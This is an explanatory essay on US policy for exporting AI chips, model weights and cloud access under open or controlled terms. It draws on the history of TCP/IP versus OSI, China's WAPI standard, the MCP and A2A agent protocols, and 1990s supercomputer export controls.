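# Open or controlled export of AI chips, model weights and cloud access: when each works

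## What is exported, and what openness and control mean

A government whose companies lead in a technology can let it spread abroad, hoping that foreigners will build on it, or restrict it, hoping that rivals will fall behind. On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce did both with artificial intelligence (AI). It named 33 groups of companies whose AI packages American diplomats will offer to foreign buyers (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026), and it announced tighter controls on AI chips for foreign data centres (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

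Two branches of the department handle this work. The International Trade Administration promotes American exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers controls on civilian goods with military uses. Even BIS professed both aims that week. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau declared itself for "promoting the global adoption of American technology" as well as for keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it against the United States. (The odd phrase "Super Intelligence", or "SI", comes from an executive order under which federal agencies now write it in place of "AI".)

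Internet protocols and advanced AI chips are very different exports, and "open" means something different for each. People who favour openness usually point to the protocols, which anyone could use and nearly everyone adopted. The chips are the main current example of restricted exports.

### Four kinds of export

A specification is a document that describes how products must behave in order to work together. For example, TCP/IP, the pair of protocols at the core of the internet, sets the format of data packets and the rules for addressing them and resending lost ones, so that a computer from a Japanese maker can exchange data with one from an American maker. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement without the permission of a single owner. Once it is published, the publisher can no longer limit who gets it. Exporting an open standard transfers only knowledge,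 so foreign recipients still have to build the product themselves.

Under an open policy on chips, any foreigner with the money may buy them, but buyers do not learn how to make them. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell to every country without publishing anything, and its customers would have to return to it for more chips. Many would also depend on CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. CUDA is a de facto standard, meaning that most users adopted it although no standards body chose it, and Nvidia alone owns it.

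Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. A developer who publishes the file containing them releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Copies cost almost nothing, so a single download can supply a whole country. Weights are a finished product rather than a specification for building one, and even their makers can barely interpret them. Developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and much of the method. Someone who has the file can adapt the model to a new task without being able to train its successor.

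The last kind of export is cloud access, which lets a foreign customer use chips or a model without receiving the hardware or the weights. The customer can rent computing power in someone else's data centre, or use a model through an API, sending it requests over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Such a service is open if anyone may sign up, even though the provider can set terms, watch for misuse and close accounts at short notice, and may keep everything behind the service secret.

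A government gives up different things when it permits publishing a specification, selling a product or publishing a file. The designers of TCP/IP gave up any say over who could make compatible products. A country that sells chips freely gives up its say over who owns those chips, but its companies keep the designs. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer decide who runs the model or for what, but it keeps most of what it needs to make the next one.

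Controlled export means that the government forbids transfers to some buyers or places, or for some uses, or allows them only with its permission. Most policies mix openness and control, letting a technology go to some people on some terms. American law has an elaborate system for deciding which people and what terms.

### How American export control works

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first checks the item against BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. The first digit gives a broad category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers, and the letter after it gives the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology, meaning the know-how to develop or produce something. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access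 and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, lists the main AI codes as 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. The weights of some models were also controlled for a time under 4E091, which classed them as technology, like blueprints, until BIS removed the code in November 2026.

The list grows as officials find new items to control. In December 2024, BIS added eight entries and revised eight more, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The entries covered chipmaking equipment, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips, and related software and technology.

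Whether a listed item needs an export licence depends partly on its destination, because BIS sorts countries into groups and attaches different requirements to each. Country Group D:5, for instance, consists of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If the item's code and destination together require a licence, and no exception applies, the exporter must ask BIS for permission to make that particular transfer.

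The outcome then depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from a refusal and the applicant has to show why the sale should go ahead. Under case-by-case review, they start with no fixed answer and weigh the buyer, the quantity and the likely use. The same legal requirement can therefore amount almost to a ban or allow a large trade. Records that a committee of the House of Representatives released in November 2026 show that companies had sought permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them, as Inquisitr reported in *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS gave the approvals over six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). It was unclear how many of the chips had arrived.

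Some rules depend on who the buyer is, wherever it is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and individuals, and an exporter may need a licence to send them even ordinary goods that other buyers in the same city could order without one. For AI chips, an exporter also needs a licence to supply any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), the text of the November rule. This requirement covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt, for example.

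Other rules depend on how the item will be used and what the exporter knows about that use. The November rule, for example, requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will be in a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to those same companies. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller who avoids asking questions gains little protection.

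Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so controls that covered only goods leaving American ports would catch very little. BIS reaches foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a foreign item if certain American technology or software went into making it, or if the factory relies on equipment derived from such technology. A Taiwanese manufacturer then needs an American licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to China. It has good reason to comply, because BIS could otherwise cut it off from the American tools it needs to operate. A separate test covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. BIS widened its reach over foreign-made goods in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026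 rule kept the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule in force worldwide.

An export can take place inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, known as a "deemed export". An engineer with Chinese citizenship and a temporary work visa may need a licence before opening a colleague's design files, but a permanent resident of the United States does not. The rule does not stop the engineer from using a finished chip, because using a chip does not reveal how to make it.

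Deemed exports involve confidential information, since information that its owner has published for anyone to read generally falls outside the regulations. A company may therefore need a licence to email a confidential technical document to one foreign engineer but not to post the same document on the open web, which can seem backwards. Publication can take a specification or a file of model weights out of export control, but not a chip.

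### Control, diffusion and leverage

These instruments can serve quite different strategies. Winter-Levy (2024) distinguished three in *The AI Export Dilemma*, after dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts in the United States, the Gulf and India.

A strategy of control would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. The club would include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which matter to the supply of chips. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. National security officials tend to favour this approach, as do analysts who expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that a data centre in the Gulf would let the host government steal model weights or, if a breakthrough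 looked close, seize the building. Winter-Levy cites Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as one precedent. Some supporters also worry that if a race between two countries becomes a race among four or five, each will have less time to test the safety of what it builds.

Supporters of diffusion want American AI in as many foreign markets as possible, as soon as possible. Chipmakers, venture capital firms and Meta, which have a clear commercial interest, have argued for versions of this. So have some analysts who expect AI to change the world slowly, as electricity did. They think a country gains much more power from a general-purpose technology by using it across the whole economy than by inventing it first, a view Winter-Levy traces to the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe. Almost all supporters of diffusion oppose controls on software, including model weights, but some accept limited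 controls on chips.

Leverage means selling on political conditions. The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe have proposed that countries wanting American chips should agree to protect model weights from theft, report AI incidents and track the chips' location. Others would ask for concessions unrelated to AI, such as a break with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, military bases or votes at the United Nations. The approach appeals to advocates of international safety standards and to diplomats seeking influence over undecided states. It requires a good estimate of how badly the other side wants the chips. Negotiation also takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about how long it waited for licences to equip its partnership with G42, an Emirati technology company.

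Control and leverage both work through the licence, which an official pursuing control mostly wants to refuse and one pursuing leverage wants to grant once the buyer has agreed to terms. Winter-Levy calls the three groupings crude, and a government can mix them. The Commerce Department's actions in November 2026 combined elements of all three. In the same month as the export packages and the new chip rule, it agreed with Qatar's government to allow exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

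### The two arguments as premises

The strategies rest on two arguments, one for openness and one for control. Each has several premises, and its conclusion follows only if all of them hold for the item in question.

The argument for openness concludes that a leading country gains more by letting foreigners have a technology than by withholding it:

1. **Users become attached to what they adopt.** A company that has trained its staff on a product and written software for it will find it expensive to leave. Network effects add to the attachment, since a product becomes more useful to each customer as others adopt it. Supporters of diffusion expect this especially in cloud computing and AI applications, where the first supplier into a market may keep it.
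2. **Attachment at one layer carries to others.** The layers of AI are chips, data centres, models and applications. The premise is that a country which builds its data centres with American chips will go on to run American models and absorb the norms that come with them. William Kimmitt, who heads the International Trade Administration, hopes for global AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".
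3. **Buyers trust the supplier enough to stay.** They have to believe that deliveries, repairs and updates will continue. A buyer who fears a cut-off can go on purchasing while preparing to leave.
4. **The security cost is smaller than the gain.** Some exports will end up helping a rival's army, a thief or a repressive police force. The premise is that the revenue and influence outweigh this harm.

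The argument for control concludes that the leading country does better to withhold the technology, at least from its rivals:

1. **Rivals lack substitutes.** Neither their own factories nor a third country can supply something adequate. In December 2024 Winter-Levy described the case for this in chips: a low share of China's advanced chips came off the production line in working order, and China could not meet even its own needs, so it was unlikely to supply anyone else.
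2. **Denial delays them.** Going without the item has to slow the rival's work. If engineers can get the same result from older chips and better software, they lose little time.
3. **The item can be contained.** The controlling government must be able to keep it from reaching the people it has refused, whether by resale, smuggling, theft or remote use.
4. **The delay is worth its cost.** The exporting country loses sales and offends the governments it turns away, and it gives them a reason to build an industry of their own. Against this stands whatever it can do with the extra time. Those who expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years think that even a brief lead could be decisive.

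## Interoperability and network effects: how TCP/IP became the internet's standard

The argument for openness assumes that users become attached to what they adopt. With a communication protocol, most of that attachment comes from other users, because a protocol is useful only if others run it too. Economists developed the theory of such markets in the mid-1980s, when TCP/IP was competing with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival backed by most governments, including that of the United States.

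### Why such markets settle on one standard

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished several sources of network effects. The effect is direct when users connect to each other, as with telephones, and indirect when it works through other products. If many people own one type of computer, for example, programmers write more software for it, which makes it more useful to its owners. Nvidia's CUDA benefits from this kind of indirect effect.

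Popular products in these markets are "inherently more valuable", as Katz and Shapiro (1994) put it in *Systems Competition and Network Effects*, so a buyer has to guess what everyone else will buy. If enough people expect a product to become popular, they buy it and make it popular. Once one product has a large enough lead, newcomers choose it because of that lead and so extend it, which economists call tipping.

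A market can tip towards the worse product by chance, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989. In his model, some buyers prefer one technology and some the other, and they arrive in random order. A run of early buyers with the same taste can put their technology so far ahead that even people who would have preferred the other one choose it. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry does not get stuck with an inferior standard if its firms have the same preferences and complete information. With incomplete information it can, because each firm will switch only if it is sure that others will too.

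An invented example shows how large a lead TCP/IP would need to win over newcomers. Suppose TCP/IP is worth 8 to an organisation before it connects to anyone, and OSI, the more elaborate design, is worth 10. Each network the organisation can reach adds 0.05. Newcomers arrive one at a time and choose whichever standard is worth more at that moment. TCP/IP needs 40 more networks than OSI to make up the initial difference of 2. Once its lead exceeds 40, every newcomer chooses it, however many networks there are in total.

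A gateway changes the sum. A gateway, or converter, is a device or program that translates between two incompatible systems, usually with some loss. Suppose that one gives the users of each protocol half the benefit of the other's networks. Every network in TCP/IP's lead now adds 0.05 for a newcomer who chooses TCP/IP but also 0.025 for one who chooses OSI, so it contributes only 0.025 to the difference, and TCP/IP needs a lead of more than 80. With 100 networks on TCP/IP and 50 on OSI, the gateway reverses the result:

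| | Value of joining TCP/IP | Value of joining OSI | Newcomer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gateway | 8 + 0.05 × 100 = 13 | 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 12.5 | TCP/IP |
| Gateway with half the benefit | 8 + 0.05 × (100 + 25) = 14.25 | 10 + 0.05 × (50 + 50) = 15 | OSI |

If the gateway passes on a fraction *g* of the benefit, the lead required is 40 / (1 − *g*) networks, or 400 when *g* is nine-tenths. With a perfect gateway, no lead is large enough, because everyone can reach everyone and only the quality of the product matters.

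A company that owns the leading product may therefore prefer bad gateways. In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, Farrell and Saloner (1992) found that a sole supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly, and that converters can leave users worse off overall. *The Economics of Networks* explains that in their model, as in the example, a converter restores only part of the benefit. Some buyers rely on it instead of joining the majority, and the market stays divided even when a single standard would have served it better.

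### How TCP/IP got its lead

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) launched the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, in 1969. Packet switching splits a message into blocks that travel separately, and the receiving computer reassembles them. British and French researchers were working on the same idea, and in 1972 an international group chaired by the American Vint Cerf formed to agree on a way to connect such networks. In 1975 the group submitted a protocol to the international body for telephone and telegraph standards, but the telecommunications engineers who dominated that body rejected it as too risky and untested.

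Cerf resigned and went to ARPA to work with Robert Kahn. The two had published the outline of TCP in 1974, drawing on a design by the French engineer Louis Pouzin. They now developed it with ARPA's contractors, so they didn't have to persuade foreign ministries or rival companies. The historian Andrew Russell describes this in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*.

Many of Cerf's former colleagues went to OSI instead. Representatives of the British computer industry proposed it in 1977 to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly to let smaller firms compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting. They divided networking into seven layers, from cables up to applications, and set up committees to write protocols for the layers. Each protocol had to pass four stages of approval. The computer engineers wanted packets to travel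 independently, while the telephone engineers wanted a connection set up for each conversation. The committees included both, which made the standards larger and more complex.

ARPA, meanwhile, awarded seven contracts in 1981 for versions of TCP/IP that would run on different computers, according to History of Computer Communications' *TCP/IP and XNS 1981*. The contract for Unix, an operating system popular in universities, went to the engineering firm BBN, which gave its code to Bill Joy at Berkeley. Berkeley distributed its own version of Unix to other universities and included TCP/IP from 1983, so computer science departments that installed it got the protocols without having to buy or write more software.

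On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. This gave TCP/IP its first sizeable group of users, but the TCP/IP internet was still tiny. It grew from 235 host computers in May 1982 to 1,961 in October 1985, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*.

The internet grew much faster after the National Science Foundation (NSF) built a national research network, NSFNET, and chose TCP/IP for it. Universities had to use TCP/IP to join. *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet* (Abbate, 2001) lists seven new regional networks from this period, from the San Francisco Bay area to New York. By October 1988 the internet had 56,000 hosts, about 29 times as many as three years earlier.

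During the same three years, the US government was preparing to abandon TCP/IP. The Defense Department had adopted it as a military standard, while the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, was promoting OSI. In 1983 the two asked the National Research Council to compare TCP with its OSI counterpart. The council found few functional differences, and in 1985 it advised the Defense Department to adopt the OSI protocol alongside TCP at once and eventually move to OSI alone. The department agreed, but noted that nobody was selling OSI products yet.

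In 1988, the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI networking products. The order became binding for new purchases on 15 August 1990, according to *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration* (Nightingale, 1991). Almost every foreign government actively opposed the internet as a non-standard American technology, according to *Untold Internet* (Internet Hall of Fame, 2015).

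Customers who needed a network could not wait for OSI. Dan Lynch, a consultant who had helped manage the ARPANET's changeover to TCP/IP, invited equipment makers to a workshop on the protocols in August 1986, and 65 companies sent people. The next year his newsletter listed more than 140 firms selling or developing TCP/IP products. Barton Burstein, a marketing manager at one of the equipment makers, said in 1987 that OSI had an industry body with a huge budget and a large technical staff at General Motors, but no product. He said TCP/IP's organisation was "Dan Lynch and his answering machine", but that it had five or six times as many customers and vendors as OSI.

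In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, got a standing ovation at a technical conference in Europe for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" Observers told Tech Monitor that American agencies had never unwrapped most of the OSI technology they bought under the mandate. The Commerce Department's standards bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dropped the requirement in May 1995. Its notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), allowed agencies to use other open, voluntary standards, including those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TCP/IP.

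### What the United States kept

The United States collected no fees from TCP/IP and could not withdraw it, but it did keep control of the internet's directory. Every domain name has to lead to one numerical address, so somebody has to maintain a master list of names and hand out the numbers. The US government had the final say over this for about three decades, as Pyzyk (2026) recounts in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*. From 1998 it exercised that power through a contract with ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, and in 2016 it handed over its role to a body of companies, governments, engineers and users from around the world.

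The power was narrow, because an American official could keep a new name off the list but could not stop a foreign firm from making routers or a foreign ministry from running TCP/IP on its own network. Using it also did political damage. Pyzyk, who advises investors on AI policy, recalls that the administration of George W. Bush blocked the creation of .xxx, a domain for pornography. The decision itself mattered little, but it raised lasting doubts about the independence of the bodies that ran the internet, and Russia and China used it to argue for moving those bodies away from American influence.

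American companies made their money from products that used the protocols. They first sold routers and other equipment, and Pyzyk lists business software, social media and cloud computing as the largest sources of value since then. Each new country that came online gave these companies a new market and let ordinary American users reach more people at no extra cost. The US government restricted the export of some technology used with the protocols, notably strong encryption, but not the protocols themselves.

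Foreign companies could also build on TCP/IP. Huawei became one of the largest makers of internet equipment, and Alibaba and Tencent built enormous businesses in China, where the government blocks many American services. China adopted the American protocol but not the American applications or the norms that were expected to come with them.

### How much of the success was due to openness

OSI was open too, and in one respect more open than TCP/IP, because any interested party had a right to help design it. Russell thinks this was its fatal flaw, because the rules let in incompatible plans and delaying tactics. IBM's representatives were especially good at exploiting the disputes. TCP/IP's designers had far fewer people to consult, and Russell titled the chapter on them in his history of open standards *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014). In April 2026,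 the internet veteran Crocker replied to a colleague's summary of Russell's thesis in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026), writing that TCP/IP's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the Defense Department.

TCP/IP was more open than OSI for anyone building a product. Anyone could implement it for free, whereas an equipment maker who wanted the OSI standards had to buy paper copies from ISO, one at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that the choice was between something free that "you just have to load" and something more complete but expensive. This suggests that it helps to make a finished standard free to use, but gives little support for letting everyone help design it.

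Subsidy is one of several explanations for TCP/IP's success that compete with free use. History of Computer Communications attributes TCP/IP's growth until the mid-1980s to government sponsorship rather than market forces. But OSI also had money from governments and some of the world's largest companies. ARPA paid for working code that people could try, while OSI's backers spent years paying for meetings. Of the two federal mandates, ARPA's 1983 order to use TCP/IP worked because the software existed and ARPA controlled the network its contractors wanted to use, whereas the Commerce Department's order to use OSI had neither advantage.

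Timing is another explanation. Noel Chiappa, an internet engineer of the period, thought Russell's article was accurate but focused too much on committees. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, stressed TCP/IP's head start in deployment, which gave it a community of users whom others wanted to reach. This is what the theory predicts, and the growth from 1985 to 1988 fits it well. But a head start was not enough for IBM, which had launched its own system for connecting computers, Systems Network Architecture, in 1974, with working products and many customers.

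The comparison with IBM is the best evidence that openness mattered. IBM had the code, the money and the early lead, and sold into the same home market, but it owned its system, while TCP/IP had no owner. Abbate concludes that no single company could dominate networking, in part because computer users preferred non-proprietary standards. They probably worried that a customer who builds everything on one supplier's protocol has little protection when the supplier raises its prices.

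The large American market explains who profited from the internet better than it explains why TCP/IP won. In *Is the Internet a U.S. Invention?*, Mowery and Simcoe write that several countries helped create the internet, but American institutions were unusually good at turning it into an industry. They point to federal research spending, the size of the domestic computer market, and competition policy that restrained AT&T and IBM. A country that published an equally good protocol without these advantages might have seen foreigners make most of the money.

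I don't think these comparisons show that TCP/IP became the standard for a single reason, because history ran only once and several of the causes depended on each other. Berkeley could give its code away because nobody owned the protocol, and people wanted the code because ARPA and the NSF had already paid for networks to connect to.

Nobody in the US government decided to export TCP/IP to gain influence, and for about a decade official policy was to replace it. The history shows that an open standard can serve the country it came from, but it is weaker evidence that officials can pick the right standard in advance.

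### WAPI, a closed standard with a government behind it

In 2003 the Chinese government announced that wireless networking equipment sold in China would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI instead of the security built into Wi-Fi. The government kept the encryption algorithm secret and gave it to a small group of Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to make a deal with one of them, possibly a competitor, and share technical details of its own products. Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China when the rule took effect. American cabinet members protested, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

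China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. It published the algorithm in January 2006, but in March ISO's members voted for the rival security standard that Wi-Fi makers already used. Chinese regulators had more success at home, where from 2009 they approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Foreign makers, including Apple, complied. Such a phone works like a nearly perfect gateway. Its owner can connect to either kind of network, so adding WAPI gives nobody a reason to leave Wi-Fi.

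A fully open WAPI might also have failed, because Wi-Fi already had millions of users and WAPI offered most of them nothing they felt they lacked. But while the algorithm was secret, foreign firms could not build WAPI products on their own, so WAPI could not spread the way TCP/IP did through Berkeley Unix. China's huge home market and its power to compel WAPI's use got it into phones but did not make it the world's standard.

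### Agent protocols in 2026

The closest parallel in AI today is a group of protocols for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers delegate tasks to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and how to contact it, so that other agents can find it.

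MCP and A2A both save a lot of programming. If 10 AI applications each need to work with 100 tools, developers without a shared protocol would have to write 1,000 separate connections. With one, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations. MCP's network effect is mostly indirect, since more applications attract more tools and more tools attract more applications. A2A's is direct, because each new agent is one more that the others can call on.

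Adoption has been fast. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls by ChatGPT users more than doubled in August 2026 and reached 98 times their January level. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services. These figures come from the protocols' promoters. The growth in tool calls covers only one company's users, and the foundation does not give the starting level. An organisation can also back a protocol without using it much.

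Neither protocol belongs to a single company any longer. Both are now under the Agentic AI Foundation, which started in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. It had 305 members in October 2026, including the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Shared ownership addresses the worry that kept customers away from IBM's system, and membership gives a Chinese firm some reason to improve the common protocols instead of sponsoring another.

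The protocols are still easy to change. The July 2026 version of MCP broke with earlier ones, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026). TCP/IP became harder to change as it grew. Internet engineers defined a new version of IP in 1996 to deal with the shortage of addresses, but by 2013 it carried only about 1 per cent of traffic. MCP may become similarly hard to change once enough companies depend on it, which gives governments and firms a reason to take part in its design now.

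The American government has tried to help standards for AI agents develop without choosing a winner. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its guidelines are voluntary, and the NSF is to fund open-source protocol development, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). This is much closer to what ARPA and the NSF did for TCP/IP than to the OSI mandate. The initiative's language is less well suited to foreign buyers, however. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim, and in the 1980s foreign governments resisted the internet because they saw it as American.

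Pyzyk thinks agent protocols could give the United States a central position in AI, as the directory of names and addresses did on the internet, and that Washington should focus on them. Pyzyk's main worry is trust. Early in 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models, and Pyzyk compares the likely damage abroad to the damage from the .xxx decision.

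The advice to build standards is sound, but the comparison with the directory is doubtful. The internet needed one master list because two organisations cannot share a name. A2A's agent cards don't require a single list, since each agent can publish its own card. A central registry might still develop, perhaps to certify that agents are what they appear to be, and whoever ran it would have some power, but there is no such registry for a government to run at present.

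A shared protocol can also make it easier to leave American models. Open Responses, which OpenAI contributed to the foundation in October 2026, gives applications a common way to exchange requests and replies with different model providers, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). A developer in Jakarta who uses it can replace an American model with a Chinese one without rewriting much of the application. American companies could gain from this if their models are the best, just as they gained from TCP/IP by having good products to sell, but the protocol will not stop their customers from switching.

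### Conditions for an open standard to succeed

TCP/IP met seven conditions, which form a checklist for other technologies. Because it met all seven, we cannot tell from this case which ones were necessary.

| Condition | TCP/IP | OSI | WAPI | MCP and A2A in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners can build it themselves from published information | Yes, for free | Yes, after buying the documents | Not before 2006 | Yes, for free |
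| Each new user makes it more valuable to the others | Strongly | Strongly, had people used it | Weakly | Yes |
| Working products exist early | Yes, in Berkeley Unix from 1983 | No | Yes, from selected firms | Yes |
| Somebody pays for it before the market does | ARPA and the NSF | Governments and companies, mainly for design | The Chinese government and its chosen firms | AI companies |
| It has a lead before a good rival arrives | Yes | No | No, Wi-Fi came first | Yes, so far |
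| No owner can later raise the price or cut users off | Yes, apart from names and addresses | Yes | No | Yes, under the foundation |
| The originating country has other products to sell with it | Equipment, software and cloud services | No single country of origin | Chips and equipment, mainly at home | Models and cloud services, with Chinese competition |

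## Foreign availability and delay: what decides whether an export control works

A foreign buyer who cannot get a licence can buy from another country, make the item at home, smuggle it or manage without. An export control works only to the extent that these alternatives are slow, poor or expensive. Foreign availability is the extent to which the buyer can get an adequate substitute elsewhere or make one. Controllability is how well governments and sellers can track the item at a cost they will accept. An item with no foreign substitute can still be hard to control. If only one American company makes a certain computer but dealers sell thousands of them, some will reach the forbidden buyer anyway.

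American law has a test of foreign availability for items controlled on national security grounds. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the Secretary of Commerce must find that a country can obtain an item of comparable quality from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity to make the American control ineffective. For China and the other countries on a Cold War-era list, a sufficient quantity is one that meets the country's military needs. An item could therefore count as available even if a rival's factories supplied its army but left its private companies short.

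If the test is met, the Secretary lifts the control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse it. The President can override the finding on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments whose companies supply the substitute. Officials can therefore either give up the control or persuade the foreign supplier's government to join it.

The procedure was too slow to be much use in its early years. Congress had envisioned 90 days for each case, but the Commerce Department took 16 months on average, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988). Some unfinished cases had been open for nearly four years. The department had trouble getting evidence and was reluctant to publish findings that the Defense Department opposed.

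### Which items a government can control

In the 1990s, the US Commerce and Defense departments had to decide how powerful a computer should be before its export needed special safeguards. In *Building on the Basics*, a study the departments sponsored, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that an export control makes sense only if three conditions hold. First, there must be important military problems that people cannot solve, or can solve only badly, without the item. Second, the countries of concern must have the scientists and armed forces to exploit it, since a supercomputer that can design a fighter aircraft is little use to a country that cannot build one. Third, the item must have features that allow effective control.

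Most of those features affect whether the manufacturer knows where its machines are. A traditional supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars and often needed its own cooling and power supply. The maker sold it directly, installed it and sent engineers to maintain it, and the engineers could see who was using it. None of this applied to a workstation that a dealer sold and the customer set up. Companies told the researchers that they would begin to lose track of a model at between about 200 and several thousand units.

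Price matters because it determines how many buyers can get a machine. A university or corporate department could often order a computer from its own budget if it cost less than about half a million dollars. Age matters because owners resell old machines. One supercomputer maker said customers removed half of its systems within four years. Some newer designs let users add processors themselves, so a buyer could import a small, legal machine and expand it past the limit without the maker finding out.

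The number of makers also affects whether an export control works. By the 1980s the United States and Japan dominated the supply of supercomputers, and from 1984 they coordinated their export rules. Dozens of companies around the world made personal computers, and the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the early models in January 1985.

Goodman and colleagues turned these tests into a range for the licensing threshold, in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The bottom of the range was the most powerful computer that the countries of concern could already get, either because they made it or because nobody could stop its resale. The top was the least computing power needed for the next important military task. In mid-1995 they put the bottom at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, while a cluster of military research tasks began at about 7,000, so a threshold between the two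 could work. The actual threshold was 1,500, which meant the government was spending effort on machines it could not control.

The researchers expected the bottom of the range to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would overtake the cluster at 7,000 and another, of military operations, at 10,000. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each task requires. A control on computers can therefore last only if new military uses keep appearing that need even larger machines.

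The Clinton administration based much of its October 1995 policy change on *Building on the Basics*. A 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls still viable but much weaker. The computers had plenty of military uses, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country would pursue effectively, and that would be severely held back without computers that could still be controlled. The government justified raising the limits again in July 1999 by calling the machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO's *Export Controls* reported that auditors could not assess the claim because nobody had clearly defined either term.

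A system may be easier or harder to control than its parts. Goodman, Levin and colleagues pointed out in *High-Performance Computing* that standard microprocessors were nearly impossible to control, because tens or hundreds fitted in a suitcase. But Intel's parallel supercomputers also contained custom chips for passing messages between processors, and their hardware was almost useless without system software that had taken hundreds of person-years to develop.

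In 1986 India's weather bureau got an American Cray supercomputer, under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers, annoyed by the conditions and the price, built their own machines from Western microprocessors and wrote the software themselves. They introduced the Param 8600 in 1992, and within a few years there were more than 30 Param systems in India, Canada, Russia and western Europe. The restrictions delayed India by several years and created a new competitor, though a small one that still depended on foreign chips.

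### What agreement among suppliers adds

A government can reduce foreign availability by getting other suppliers to refuse the same buyers. After the Second World War, the United States recognised that its controls would fail if the Soviet Union could buy the same goods elsewhere, according to International Business-Government Counsellors, a consulting firm. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what to withhold from the communist countries. In a 1951 law, the United States threatened to cut off aid to governments that did not cooperate.

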